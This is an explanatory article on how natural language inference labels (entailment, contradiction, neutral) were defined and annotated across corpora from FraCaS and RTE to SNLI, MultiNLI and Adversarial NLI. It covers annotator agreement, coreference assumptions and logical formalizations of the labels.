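# Entailment, contradiction and neutral: how natural language inference labels were defined and how they are used to judge model outputs against a given context

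## What does it mean for one text to entail, contradict or be neutral to another?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, first used it to test programs' reading comprehension. Developers have since used it to check what language models write. A developer gives a model some documents and a question, and a second program compares the model's answer with the documents.

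The premise is the text a reader takes as given, and the hypothesis is the text the reader judges against it. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters simple examples that all share the premise "A woman is on a beach with her feet in the water." The hypothesis "The woman is outside" is an entailment, since anyone on a beach is outside. "The woman is in her living room" is a contradiction. "The woman has brown hair" is neutral, because the premise gives no information about her hair.

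All three labels describe a relation between two texts, not whether either text is true. The woman may well have brown hair, and if the premise is wrong (she is actually at home), an entailed hypothesis can be wrong too.

### The logician's definition and the working one

In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world in which the premise is true. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, so one conceivable exception, however far-fetched, defeats an entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski point out that this definition depends on words having fixed meanings that could be written down in advance and applied in any context. Such meanings are hard to specify for ordinary text, and language researchers have rarely if ever tested their programs directly against the formal definition.

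The definition they used instead comes from the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, competitions that began in 2005 under PASCAL, a European research network. The organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, had noticed that many applications need to recognise whether one text supports another. Suppose someone asks a search system what Peugeot manufactures, and the system finds a sentence about a politician's visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory. To answer "cars", it has to recognise that the sentence supports "Peugeot manufactures cars". In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers defined entailment by what people would typically infer from the text, using a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. By 2006 they had sharpened the wording so that a premise entails a hypothesis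 if someone who reads the premise would typically conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

The two definitions give different labels to an item from the first challenge. The premise describes a shootout at Guadalajara airport in Mexico in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo and six others. The hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. It is logically possible that he was wounded in the shooting and died of his wounds in 1994, so the premise does not strictly entail the hypothesis. The organisers discussed this possibility but marked the item True because the context seems to imply that he died that year. With three labels, a strict reader would mark the pair neutral rather than entailment, the label an ordinary reader would choose.

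The organisers set no numerical threshold for "most likely". They told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable and to leave out vague examples where the probability was positive but not clearly very high. This made the labels cleaner but left fewer of the cases where a definition based on likelihood is hardest to apply. The organisers called the task definition "clearly not mature yet" and expected it to change.

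### From FraCaS to RTE-4

The idea of three answers is older than RTE and goes back at least to FraCaS, a mid-1990s European project on computational semantics, the study of how programs can represent meaning. In *Using the Framework*, Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) argued that the best test of a system's semantic ability was inference, where the system is given some text and then a claim, and must determine whether the claim follows. They insisted on including claims that do not follow, because otherwise a system that always answered "yes" would pass.

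When a program fails to find a proof, the claim may not follow, or the program may not have searched long enough. No general procedure can always tell which, because even first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") is undecidable, and natural language can express more than first-order logic can. Cooper and colleagues considered limiting the test to claims that the text either proves or refutes, which would have left only two answers. They thought this might do as a start. But people can tell that countless claims do not follow from a text, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that this ability matters just as much as recognizing what does follow.

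Each FraCaS question is answered Yes, No or Don't know, based on one or more premises. Given "An Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature", the answer to whether an Irishman won a Nobel prize is Yes. If the premise and the question are swapped, the answer is Don't know, since the prize could have been for physics. If no really great tenors are modest, the answer to whether there are really great tenors who are modest is No. Answers could rely only on the premises unless an item indicated otherwise, so FraCaS is much closer to the logician's definition of entailment than to the later RTE one.

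In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, MacCartney later put the items into a machine-readable file and rewrote each question as a declarative hypothesis. Of the 346 problems, 180 have the answer Yes, 94 have Don't know and only 31 have No. The other 41 have answers such as "Not many" or "At most two", which can't be placed in one of the three categories without an editor's judgment.

The first RTE challenge used two labels, True and False, in equal numbers. False covered both hypotheses that the premise rules out and hypotheses that it leaves open. Combining them may not matter much for a search engine, because the passage fails to support the answer either way, but it matters a great deal for finding conflicts between texts. The third challenge included a three-way pilot in 2007, and RTE-4 made the three-way version part of the main event in 2008, with the labels entailment, contradiction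 and unknown. In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) treat the three-way scheme as standard from RTE-4 onward. Later corpora, including the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) of 2015, use "neutral" instead of "unknown".

The best accuracy on the three-way task at RTE-4 was 68.5%. When the organisers merged contradiction and unknown back into a single label, the best score was 72%.

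### Contradiction needs its own definition

Under the strict definition, two sentences contradict each other if there is no possible world in which both are true. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) thought this too narrow to be useful. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, they proposed that two sentences are contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. For example, they label "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" a contradiction. Each could have sold the other a boat, but a reader who met these sentences in two accounts of the same deal would think that somebody had mixed up the buyer and the seller.

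This extends the RTE approach from entailment to contradiction. Entailment covers what is very likely given the premise, contradiction covers what is very unlikely, and neutral covers everything in between. Neutral therefore has no test of its own, and changing the threshold for either of the other labels changes what counts as neutral.

de Marneffe wrote guidelines for applying the definition, which assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used for the 2007 pilot. She gives them in a single-author paper of the same name, *Finding contradictions in text*. The annotator imagines two documents from about the same time, one containing each passage, and considers whether it is very unlikely that both are true. There should be a clear basis for the answer. One premise reports that a court found two men guilty of murdering Shapour Bakhtiar and his secretary, whose bodies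 turned up in August 1991, and the hypothesis is that Bakhtiar died in 1989. That counts as a contradiction, because it is not very plausible that nobody found the bodies for over 18 months. Reports of a suicide bombing at a police station in Mosul and a car bombing outside one south of Baghdad, each with five dead, get the label unknown. They could easily both be true.

According to de Marneffe and colleagues, contradiction is harder to detect than entailment, partly because it requires some understanding of what the premise makes impossible or at least very unlikely. In one example, the premise says that police defused some rockets while about 100 people were working inside the plant, and the hypothesis is "100 people were injured". A program can rule out entailment by checking that the premise mentions no injuries. To detect the contradiction, it has to infer that defused rockets do not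 go off and therefore injure nobody.

The other reason is that the two texts have to be about the same event. A sentence giving the diameter of Pluto's moon as about 25 miles does not contradict one giving the diameter of Titan as 5,100 kilometres, because these are different moons. A program can ignore this problem when judging entailment, because an unsupported hypothesis is not entailed either way, but it has to address it when judging contradiction. Deciding whether two texts describe the same event also takes world knowledge. Two reports that place Kennedy's assassination in Texas and in Washington must conflict, since it happened once, whereas two reports of attacks on Iraqi convoys in different places probably describe two attacks.

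The results support this, at least for the software of the time. The system that de Marneffe and colleagues built found roughly a third of the contradictions in the third challenge's development data. It was right about 55% of the contradictions it reported, and 62% after they added steps to filter out pairs about different events. There were also few examples to learn from, since contradictions made up between 9% and 20% of the pairs in the RTE sets that they annotated.

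Some contradictions are much easier to detect than others, though. Those involving negation, opposite words or mismatched numbers or dates can often be recognized from the wording alone. They made up about a third of the contradictions in the RTE development data, but 56% of the 131 that de Marneffe and colleagues gathered from news, Wikipedia and similar sources. For instance, as a death toll rises, successive reports give different numbers. A program's score on contradictions therefore depends heavily on where the contradictions came from.

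### Who decides which inferences count?

The RTE definition had critics from the beginning. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, liked the idea of the challenge but wanted its organisers to define precisely which inferences were allowed. (Crouch had also worked on FraCaS.) In their view, an author is responsible for a limited range of things:

- What the words themselves guarantee. If Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night, he was in Baghdad on Sunday night.
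- What the author takes for granted in choosing a certain construction, which linguists call a conventional implicature. "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" commits its author to Bush having been right, even though the sentence is negative.
- What a cooperative author would normally be understood to mean, or a conversational implicature. "I had the time to read your paper" suggests that I read it, but the speaker can take this back without contradiction by adding "but I decided to go play tennis instead".

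To these they would add a small stock of shared knowledge, such as the calendar and the fact that Baghdad is in Iraq.

They then went through items from the first challenge and found several that fit no category. One is labeled True because hippos coming into conflict with people is taken to entail a hippopotamus attacking a human, although many conflicts are not attacks. In another, a statement that al Qaida "claimed" to have kidnapped an American is taken to establish the kidnapping. I think the most damaging examples are a pair that need about the same amount of outside knowledge. Annotators could use the knowledge that "BSE" stands for bovine spongiform encephalopathy in an article on mad cow disease (True), but apparently not that "Teen Spirit" is short for the Nirvana song "Smells Like Teen Spirit" (False). An appeal to "common background knowledge" does not explain the difference in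 labels.

Christopher Manning, a co-author of the 2008 contradiction paper, took the other side in 2006. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, he objected to experts prescribing which inferences a text licenses, and argued that the annotation task should feel natural to untrained people and that programs should model the inferences people actually make in practical settings, including implicatures. The abstract of a 2006 talk in Stanford University's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* describes the goal as drawing conclusions "as a human would", using whatever common sense that requires. For example, if a text says that Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US, one should be able to conclude that the US has farming subsidies.

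Zaenen and colleagues could accept that conclusion too, since nobody can abolish what does not exist and the author takes the subsidies for granted. They and Manning disagree about cases like the hippos. If most readers would accept "conflict" as meaning "attack", Manning considers that a fact about human inference which a good program should reproduce, while Zaenen and colleagues consider it a common mistake. Zaenen and colleagues also doubted that more data alone would soon fix the problem, because the distinctions are subtle and developers need to know about them to build them in.

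De Marneffe and colleagues later explicitly disagreed with Zaenen and colleagues about whether conflicting reports contradict each other. In one example, eyewitnesses said that Jean Charles de Menezes jumped over a turnstile at a London Underground station, while leaked documents suggested that he walked in casually. Both reports can be accurate about what their sources said. De Marneffe and colleagues still count the pair as a contradiction, because a person looking for discrepancies would want to know about it.

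Neither side won the argument outright. Both preferred the word "inference" to "entailment" because the task had moved so far from logic, and the name NLI reflects that preference. In practice, though, the field followed Manning's approach, and SNLI and its successors relied on short instructions and untrained workers. If ordinary readers set the standard, it is less reliable where they disagree with one another.

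### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators using Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that measures how much more often they agree than they would by chance.

First take a single premise and hypothesis, and suppose that five people label them. Five people form ten possible pairs. If four choose entailment and one chooses neutral, six of those ten pairs agree, so the agreement on this item is 0.6. With a split of three to two it would be 0.4. The average over all items is the observed agreement, P. Next comes the agreement that chance would produce, Pₑ: square each label's share of all the votes and add up the squares. Then

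κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If observed agreement is 0.80 and annotators use the three labels equally often, chance agreement is 3 × (1/3)², or about 0.33, and kappa is 0.70. If instead 90% of the votes are for entailment and 5% for each of the other labels, chance agreement rises to 0.815, and the same observed agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero. A raw agreement percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of labels.

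In the second RTE challenge, any two annotators agreed on an average of 89.2% of the test items. Chance agreement is about 50% when two labels are balanced, and the reported kappa was 0.78. The organisers then removed the 18.2% of pairs on which annotators disagreed and a further 25.5% that seemed controversial, too difficult or redundant, so the remaining items were much less contentious than the original set. Kappa also cannot show that the annotators are right, since five people could agree perfectly while all mistaking a conflict with a hippo for an attack.

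### What an NLI model returns

When annotators disagree, the majority's choice usually becomes the corpus's gold label, the answer that counts as correct. An NLI model is a classifier that learns from many of these labeled examples. Blanck and colleagues describe it as learning a function that takes two sentences and returns a label.

There is normally a step before the label. The model computes one score for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Take the woman on the beach again, with the hypothesis "The woman is on holiday." A model might produce scores of 1.0 for entailment, 2.2 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction (these numbers are invented). The probabilities are then:

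| Label | Probability |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.22 |
| Neutral | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 0.03 |

The highest probability decides the label, so the model returns neutral.

The 0.22 is the weight that the model puts on "entailment" as the right label for the pair, not the chance that the woman is on holiday. For "The woman has brown hair", a good model should give neutral a probability close to 1, because the premise leaves her hair colour open, however common brown hair is. Nor does 0.22 mean that 22% of readers would choose entailment; Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the uncertainty of the models they tested did not match the disagreement among people. The label alone also doesn't show how close the decision was. A model returns neutral when that label has a probability of 0.98, but also when it has 0.40 and the other two have 0.35 and 0.25.

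## How did SNLI and its successors define and collect the labels?

An NLI model learns the labels from its training examples, so in practice the people who wrote and labeled those examples decided what the labels mean. For a decade there were few examples. Each RTE challenge supplied fewer than a thousand pairs, far too few to train a neural network. SICK, a corpus from a 2014 competition, had 4,500 training pairs, but the partly automatic process that produced them left misleading patterns in the data.

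*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented SNLI, a corpus about a hundred times larger, with 570,152 sentence pairs. People wrote every sentence and chose every label. Manning, who had argued that the task should feel natural to untrained people, co-wrote the paper.

### Are the two sentences about the same thing?

Bowman and colleagues also wanted to fix a problem that more data would not solve. Readers often can't tell whether two sentences are about the same thing, as de Marneffe and colleagues had found with their examples about moons and convoys. Linguists call it coreference when two expressions refer to the same person, object or event.

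In one example from the SNLI paper, the premise is that a boat sank in the Pacific, and the hypothesis is that a boat sank in the Atlantic. If both sentences describe the same sinking, they contradict each other. If they describe two different boats, the label is neutral. Annotators can't tell which is the case from the sentences alone, so two careful annotators could reasonably choose different labels. The whole corpus therefore needs a single rule.

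Annotators could either never or always assume that two sentences describe the same event, but both rules cause problems. If they never assume it, two sentences about a boat sinking could always be about different boats, and almost nothing would count as a contradiction except a clash with a sweeping claim such as "No boat has ever sunk in the Atlantic". If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today" because a single event can't be both a judicial appointment and a lunch, yet most people would call that pair neutral.

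Entailment has the same difficulty. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" if "the city" means New York. If it could mean some other city, the label is neutral.

For SNLI, the researchers made both sentences captions for the same photo. A worker who reads "A dog is lying in the grass" has good reason to think that this dog is the photo's main subject and that no other dog appears in it. A caption that says the dog is running is then about the same dog, so it contradicts the first. Bowman and colleagues thought that this greatly reduced the problem but didn't completely solve it, since a photo may show two dogs. In effect, they assumed that both sentences describe the same situation, a rule under which a sentence about a sandwich contradicts one about a court appointment. The rule does less harm with captions because people seldom caption a photo with something unrelated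 to it.

### Captions for a photo the workers never saw

Almost all the premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photos. Crowdworkers, not the photographers, had written these captions, so most are literal descriptions of a scene.

Bowman and colleagues recruited their own workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions, using only the original caption "and what you know about the world". The instructions gave examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

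- One new caption had to be definitely true of the photo, such as "There are animals outdoors."
- One had to be a caption that might be true, such as "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- One had to be definitely false, such as "The pets are sitting on a couch." The instructions explained that the dogs can't be running and sitting at once.

The three sentences, each paired with the original caption, became an entailment, a neutral pair and a contradiction. The instructions did not use those terms or state a rule about coreference. The last example implies one, because it is a contradiction only if the pets on the couch are the same animals as the dogs in the field.

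About 2,500 workers took part. They could consult a page of frequently asked questions but had no annotation manual, so the labels reflect their intuitions about what sentences mean, as Bowman noted in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* (2016). Bowman checked 100 random test pairs by hand and found that 47 required common sense, such as knowing that a girl making a snow angel is playing in snow. FraCaS had tested something much narrower because it banned most outside information.

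The researchers withheld the photos so that the label would depend on the text alone. Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018) later measured the effect of this choice in *Grounded Textual Entailment* by reviewing a sample of 527 test pairs with and without the photos. Seeing the photo overturned 31% of the neutral labels, but only about 1% of the entailment and contradiction labels. This makes sense because a photo often settles what its caption leaves open, such as whether people trying to get warm are outdoors. A neutral label in SNLI therefore means that the caption doesn't settle the question, though the scene itself might.

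This method was efficient because workers received a label and then wrote a sentence to fit it. Contradictions had been scarce in the RTE sets, but SNLI's workers wrote them on request, and each label covers about a third of the corpus. However, people writing to a given label fall into habits, which left cues in the wording that a model can use to guess the label without comparing the two texts.

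### Five votes and a gold label

To check whether other readers would choose the label the writer had in mind, Bowman and colleagues sent 56,951 pairs, about a tenth of the corpus, to four more workers each. With the writer's label, each pair had five votes. When they found random guessing in an early batch, they deleted it and limited the job to about 30 workers they trusted.

The gold label is the one that at least three of the five people chose. One validated pair has the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". The votes were:

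| Voter | Label |
|---|---|
| Writer of the hypothesis | Neutral |
| Second worker | Neutral |
| Third worker | Entailment |
| Fourth worker | Contradiction |
| Fifth worker | Neutral |

The gold label is neutral, with three of the five votes. This is sensible because the premise doesn't specify the kind of costume, although it is easy to imagine someone accepting the hypothesis as a fair restatement. The vote for contradiction is harder to explain. Only three of the ten possible pairs of voters agree, so the item's agreement, as defined for Fleiss' kappa, is 0.3. The gold label doesn't record this disagreement, so a model trained on gold labels gets the same "neutral" here as it would for a pair with five neutral votes.

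All five people agreed on 58.3% of the pairs, and only 2.0% had no label with three votes. Those pairs have a dash in place of a gold label, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of their experiments. The gold label matched the writer's label for 91.2% of pairs, and the other workers outvoted the writer on 6.8%. The overall kappa was 0.70, with 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. People probably agreed least on neutral because it borders on both of the other labels.

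These figures cover only the validated pairs. The other 513,000 or so have only the label their writer intended. If they resemble the validated pairs, a vote would overturn or fail to confirm about 9% of those labels, or roughly 45,000. All 20,000 pairs in the development and test sets went through the vote. Most training labels therefore come from one person each, while researchers score models against the majority label from five people.

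The majority label can also be wrong. When Vu and colleagues reviewed their sample without the photos, they rejected 16% of the contradiction labels, compared with 7% of the entailment labels and 2% of the neutral ones, even though contradiction had the highest agreement among SNLI's workers. They may have rejected more contradiction labels because they were less willing than the workers to assume that both sentences described the same thing.

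### MultiNLI: the same task without the photos

Captions describe what someone can see at one moment, so SNLI contains very little about time, belief or obligation, and words such as "yesterday", "know" and "should" are rare. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) kept SNLI's method but took its premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including telephone conversations, government documents, fundraising letters, travel guides, fiction and the official report on the September 11 attacks. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI, has about 433,000 pairs. Five of the ten genres appear only in the development and test sets, so that researchers can measure how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text.

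MultiNLI's labels are defined more simply in the instructions given to its 387 workers than in the paper. In the paper, Williams and colleagues define an entailed hypothesis as one that is "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true", a contradictory one as necessarily false or inappropriate, and a neutral one as neither. "Appropriate" presumably covers text that can't be true or false, such as a question. The instructions for non-fiction asked workers for one sentence that was "definitely correct" about the situation or event in the premise, one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect". The researchers adapted the instructions to the genre and used five versions in all, including a separate one for the September 11 report because of its potentially emotional content.

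Without a photo, the problem of the two boats might have returned. Williams and colleagues expected it to, and they doubted that anyone could write rules about coreference that untrained workers would understand. They were surprised by how little trouble it caused. After a pilot phase and some discussion with the workers, they validated all 40,000 development and test pairs in the same way as SNLI's, and the results were almost identical:

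| Result of validation | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All five votes agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| A single vote matches the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| The gold label matches the writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| No label has three votes | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Williams and colleagues concluded that their workers had settled on a single definition of the task. That seems right, but the agreement rate does not show which definition it was. The examples are more informative. In one pair from the corpus's web page, *The Multi-Genre NLI Corpus* by Williams, Nangia and Bowman, the premise comes from a telephone call in which someone mentions dressing more casually in August, when everybody is on vacation. The hypothesis is that August is a blackout month for vacations "in the company". The pair is labeled a contradiction, which only makes sense if the caller is talking about that company. Workers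 apparently went on assuming a shared situation, even without a photo to justify it.

Nobody had tested whether this was the best way to collect NLI data until Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) compared five methods in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*. Nineteen professional annotators produced 8,500 training pairs with each method. The first method followed MultiNLI's closely. In the second, the premise was a whole paragraph. In two others, annotators edited prefilled text, which was either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from elsewhere. In the last, they saw two similar premises and wrote one sentence that was true of only one of them and another that was false of only one. The researchers left neutral pairs out of this method because they found no intuitive way to collect them.

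All four alternatives weakened the link between particular words and particular labels. However, the data was mainly meant to prepare models for other language tasks, and none of the alternatives did this better than the original method.

### Adversarial NLI: writing to fool a model

By the late 2010s, the best models were scoring about as well as people on SNLI, partly by relying on surface cues. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, responded by having workers write examples that a current model got wrong. For each example:

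1. A writer received a passage of several sentences and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label.
2. The model labeled the pair, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each label.
3. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
4. If the model was wrong, the writer explained why it might have failed, and two other people labeled the pair. If they disagreed, a third person broke the tie. Two of these verifiers could together overrule the writer, and the researchers discarded pairs on which nobody agreed.

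Step 4 is essential. Without it, a writer could beat the model simply by writing a hypothesis that did not fit the target label.

In the first of three rounds, the writers had to fool a model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. For the later rounds, the researchers trained stronger models on the new examples as well. Model errors confirmed by other people made up 18.3% of the examples in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, and the average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4. The finished corpus has 162,865 training pairs, 3,200 development pairs and 3,200 test pairs. The development and test sets contain only confirmed errors, while the training set also includes the pairs that the model got right, which nobody checked.

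In one example from the second round, the passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat and contrasts them with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The writer intended a contradiction, but the model chose entailment. The first verifier chose contradiction and the second chose neutral, so a third verifier decided the label and chose contradiction.

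Some of the cleverest examples show how much the short label definitions leave the reader to decide. One passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film and remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The label is entailment, and both verifiers agreed. The label was correct in 2019, when the writer came up with the hypothesis, but has been wrong ever since. The hypothesis also uses one title to refer to two films. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that NLI annotation guidelines do not specify the date at which a reader should judge the hypothesis.

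In another example, the passage says that Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis says that he gave some of it. A logician would call this entailment, since anyone who gives all of something gives some of it. Although the instructions asked for something "definitely incorrect", the writer and both verifiers called it a contradiction, because in ordinary conversation "some" suggests "not all".

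Nie and colleagues report kappas between 0.68 and 0.72 for the three rounds, close to SNLI's 0.70. But the comparison overstates agreement in their corpus, because they calculated kappa on the development and test sets, which exclude any pair where the verifiers rejected the writer's label or could not agree.

### When the texts do not share a scene

Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, named the assumption behind these corpora "reference determinacy", meaning that annotators treat the premise and the hypothesis as referring to the same context. In one SNLI example, the premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction. But the sentences conflict only if the crowd is beside that road at the same time. Otherwise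 they describe two unrelated drivers, and the label should be neutral.

Among the 100 pairs that Bowman tagged by hand, two were completely unrelated, and both were labeled contradiction, which he described as the usual label for such pairs. This is the same problem as in the Ginsburg example. Vu and colleagues give another example of an unrelated pair, a person surfing a small wave and a woman trying to sleep on her bed, and point out that RTE and SICK did not treat unrelated sentences this way.

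The different conventions may explain a result in the original SNLI paper. Bowman and colleagues trained a neural network on SNLI and tested it on SICK, where it labeled only 46.7% of the pairs correctly. It labeled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. They suspected that subtle differences in how the two corpora presented the task were responsible.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect more directly. They took factual claims, searched Wikipedia for related passages, and paired each claim with sentences from pages that were probably about something else. They labeled 1,143 of these pairs themselves. Of these, 905 were neutral, 66 were contradictions and 37 were entailments, and in the remaining 135 it was unclear whether the two texts were about the same thing. They then trained the same network on different NLI corpora and compared its answers with theirs:

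| Training data | "Contradiction" answers that were right | Neutral pairs labeled neutral |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8% | 22% |
| MultiNLI | 11% | 42% |
| Adversarial NLI | 19% | 67% |

The network found at least 90% of the real contradictions with each of these corpora, but it also predicted many contradictions where there were none. Another NLI model made this kind of error when it classified a sentence about deposits of rare-earth elements, with no location given, as contradicting the claim that Wales has a region rich in coal.

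These error rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues chose only pairs that this other model had already labeled entailment or contradiction, so the set consists of likely mistakes. The differences between the corpora are still informative. Adversarial NLI did best of the three and arguably enforced the shared context least, but it differs from the others in so many ways that this may not be why it did best.

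A second experiment is better evidence about the cause. Chen and colleagues combined five corpora and removed the entailment and contradiction pairs whose two sentences shared few words, reasoning that many of those labels depended on an assumed shared scene. The proportion of neutral pairs that the network labeled correctly rose from 54% to 69%, but the proportion of its "contradiction" answers that were right rose only from 16% to 20%.

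Several of the same researchers had already run into the problem in *PropSegmEnt* (2022), a corpus that compares separate documents about the same events. It contains very few contradictions, which they attribute partly to the documents mostly agreeing on the facts. They speculate that it was also hard to tell whether two statements referred to the same thing, and argue that contradiction needs a more precise practical definition when annotators can't assume a shared context. That assumption is often unsafe when checking model responses, because a search system may well supply a document about a different person or year from the one in the response.

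### How the corpora worded the labels

Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier (2017), in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises*, also changed the wording of the question. Their premise is a set of four captions for one photo, and instead of using SNLI's "definitely", they asked whether the hypothesis could "very probably" describe the same scene, which is closer to the RTE definition. In one item, all four captions describe a couple eating ice cream in a park, and the hypothesis "A shirtless man sitting" is labelled a contradiction. None of the captions rules out a shirtless man, but Lai and colleagues reason that somebody would have mentioned him. Under SNLI's instructions, "might be true" would fit better.

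They also addressed coreference explicitly, telling annotators to answer "No" if the sentences contradicted each other or appeared to describe two completely separate events. SNLI workers had to work out for themselves how to handle coreference.

Agreement was lower than in SNLI. No label had a majority for 10% of the items, compared with 2% in SNLI. On average, about four of the five annotators chose the final label when it was entailment or contradiction, but only about two did when it was neutral. The looser wording may have contributed. Another reason may be that the hypotheses weren't written to fit a label. They were simplified versions of existing captions, some of them for unrelated photos. SNLI's workers had tried to write clear cases, so its agreement figures are probably higher than they would be for sentences written for other purposes, such as model responses.

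Small changes in wording can move the boundary between labels. SNLI defines neutral as a caption that "might be" true, which, taken literally, includes captions that are certainly true. The wording in Adversarial NLI excludes them. The 2020 comparison of methods dropped "definitely" from entailment but kept it for contradiction, and it told annotators to keep neutral sentences on the same topic as the premise. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) describes a validation task with a fourth option, "I don't understand", so that confused workers did not have to choose one of the three labels.

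| Corpus or task | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Bowman and colleagues, 2015 | "definitely a true description of the photo" | "might be a true description of the photo" | "definitely a false description of the photo" |
| MultiNLI (non-fiction version), Williams and colleagues, 2017 | "definitely correct" about the situation or event | "might be correct" about it | "definitely incorrect" about it |
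| Multiple premises, Lai and colleagues, 2017 | Yes: the sentence can "definitely (or very probably)" describe the scene | Unknown: "not enough information to decide" | No: it can "probably not" describe the scene, or the events seem completely separate |
| Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues, 2019 | "definitely correct" given the passage | "neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect" | "definitely incorrect" given the passage |
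| Comparison of methods, Bowman and colleagues, 2020 | "says something true" about the fact or situation | "may or may not be true", on the same topic | "definitely does not say something true" about it |
| Validation task, *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, 2020 | "definitely correct" | "maybe correct" | "definitely incorrect" |

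## What logical relation do the labels encode?

SNLI's annotators had to write sentences that were "definitely" true or false, but the instructions didn't define "definitely". This may not matter much for a single pair, but it does when people combine labels. If one sentence contradicts another, does the second also contradict the first? If a report entails its summary and the summary entails a headline, does the report entail the headline? A developer who checks an answer against a summary, because the full document is too long, assumes that entailment carries over in this way.

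Blanck and colleagues tried to work out which definition SNLI's labels follow. They derived what each of three candidate definitions implies about related pairs, then compared these implications with the labels that a model trained on SNLI gave.

### Why "if a then b" leaves no room for neutral

Call the premise a and the hypothesis b. The simplest idea is that a entails b when "if a then b" is true, and contradicts b when "if a then not b" is true. Wang, Sun and Xing proposed this in 2019, and kept neutral for pairs with no clear relation. But in classical propositional logic, the basic logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", there are no such pairs:

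- "If a then b" is false only when a is true and b is false.
- "If a then not b" is false only when a is true and b is true.

A neutral pair would need both statements to be false, so b would have to be false and true at once.

If the woman on the beach does have brown hair, then "if she is on a beach, she has brown hair" counts as true and the pair becomes an entailment, although the beach has nothing to do with her hair. A neutral label depends on what else could be true, such as her having a different hair color, and the definition covers only what is actually true.

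### Two definitions that use possible worlds

Many descriptions of the labels use a word like "must" or "necessarily". *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), a set of test pairs about negation, uses "must" to define both entailment and contradiction. Given "She didn't promise to help him", the hypothesis "She promised not to help him" is neutral, since she may have promised nothing.

Modal logic is the branch of logic that deals with such words. It adds two symbols. A box, □, in front of a statement means that the statement is true in every possible world, and a diamond, ◇, means that it is true in at least one. The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if ... then". Blanck and colleagues use them to write two better definitions:

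| Label | Strict conditional | Possible premise |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | □(a → b) | ◇a ∧ □(a → b) |
| Contradiction | □(a → ¬b) | ◇a ∧ □(a → ¬b) |
| Neutral | ◇(a ∧ b) ∧ ◇(a ∧ ¬b) | □¬a ∨ (◇(a ∧ b) ∧ ◇(a ∧ ¬b)) |

The strict conditional formalizes the logician's definition of entailment, that b is true in every world where a is true. A pair is neutral if a and b are both true in some world, and a is true but b is false in another. This correctly makes the example about the woman's hair neutral, because she is on the beach with brown hair in some worlds and with black hair in others. Blanck and colleagues leave open which worlds count, but suggest including only those similar enough to the real one, since SNLI's workers could use what they knew about the world.

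When the premise can't be true, as in "The dog is running and the dog is not running", no world can be a counterexample to □(a → b) or to □(a → ¬b), whatever b is. Under the strict conditional, the premise therefore both entails and contradicts every sentence, a result logicians call the principle of explosion.

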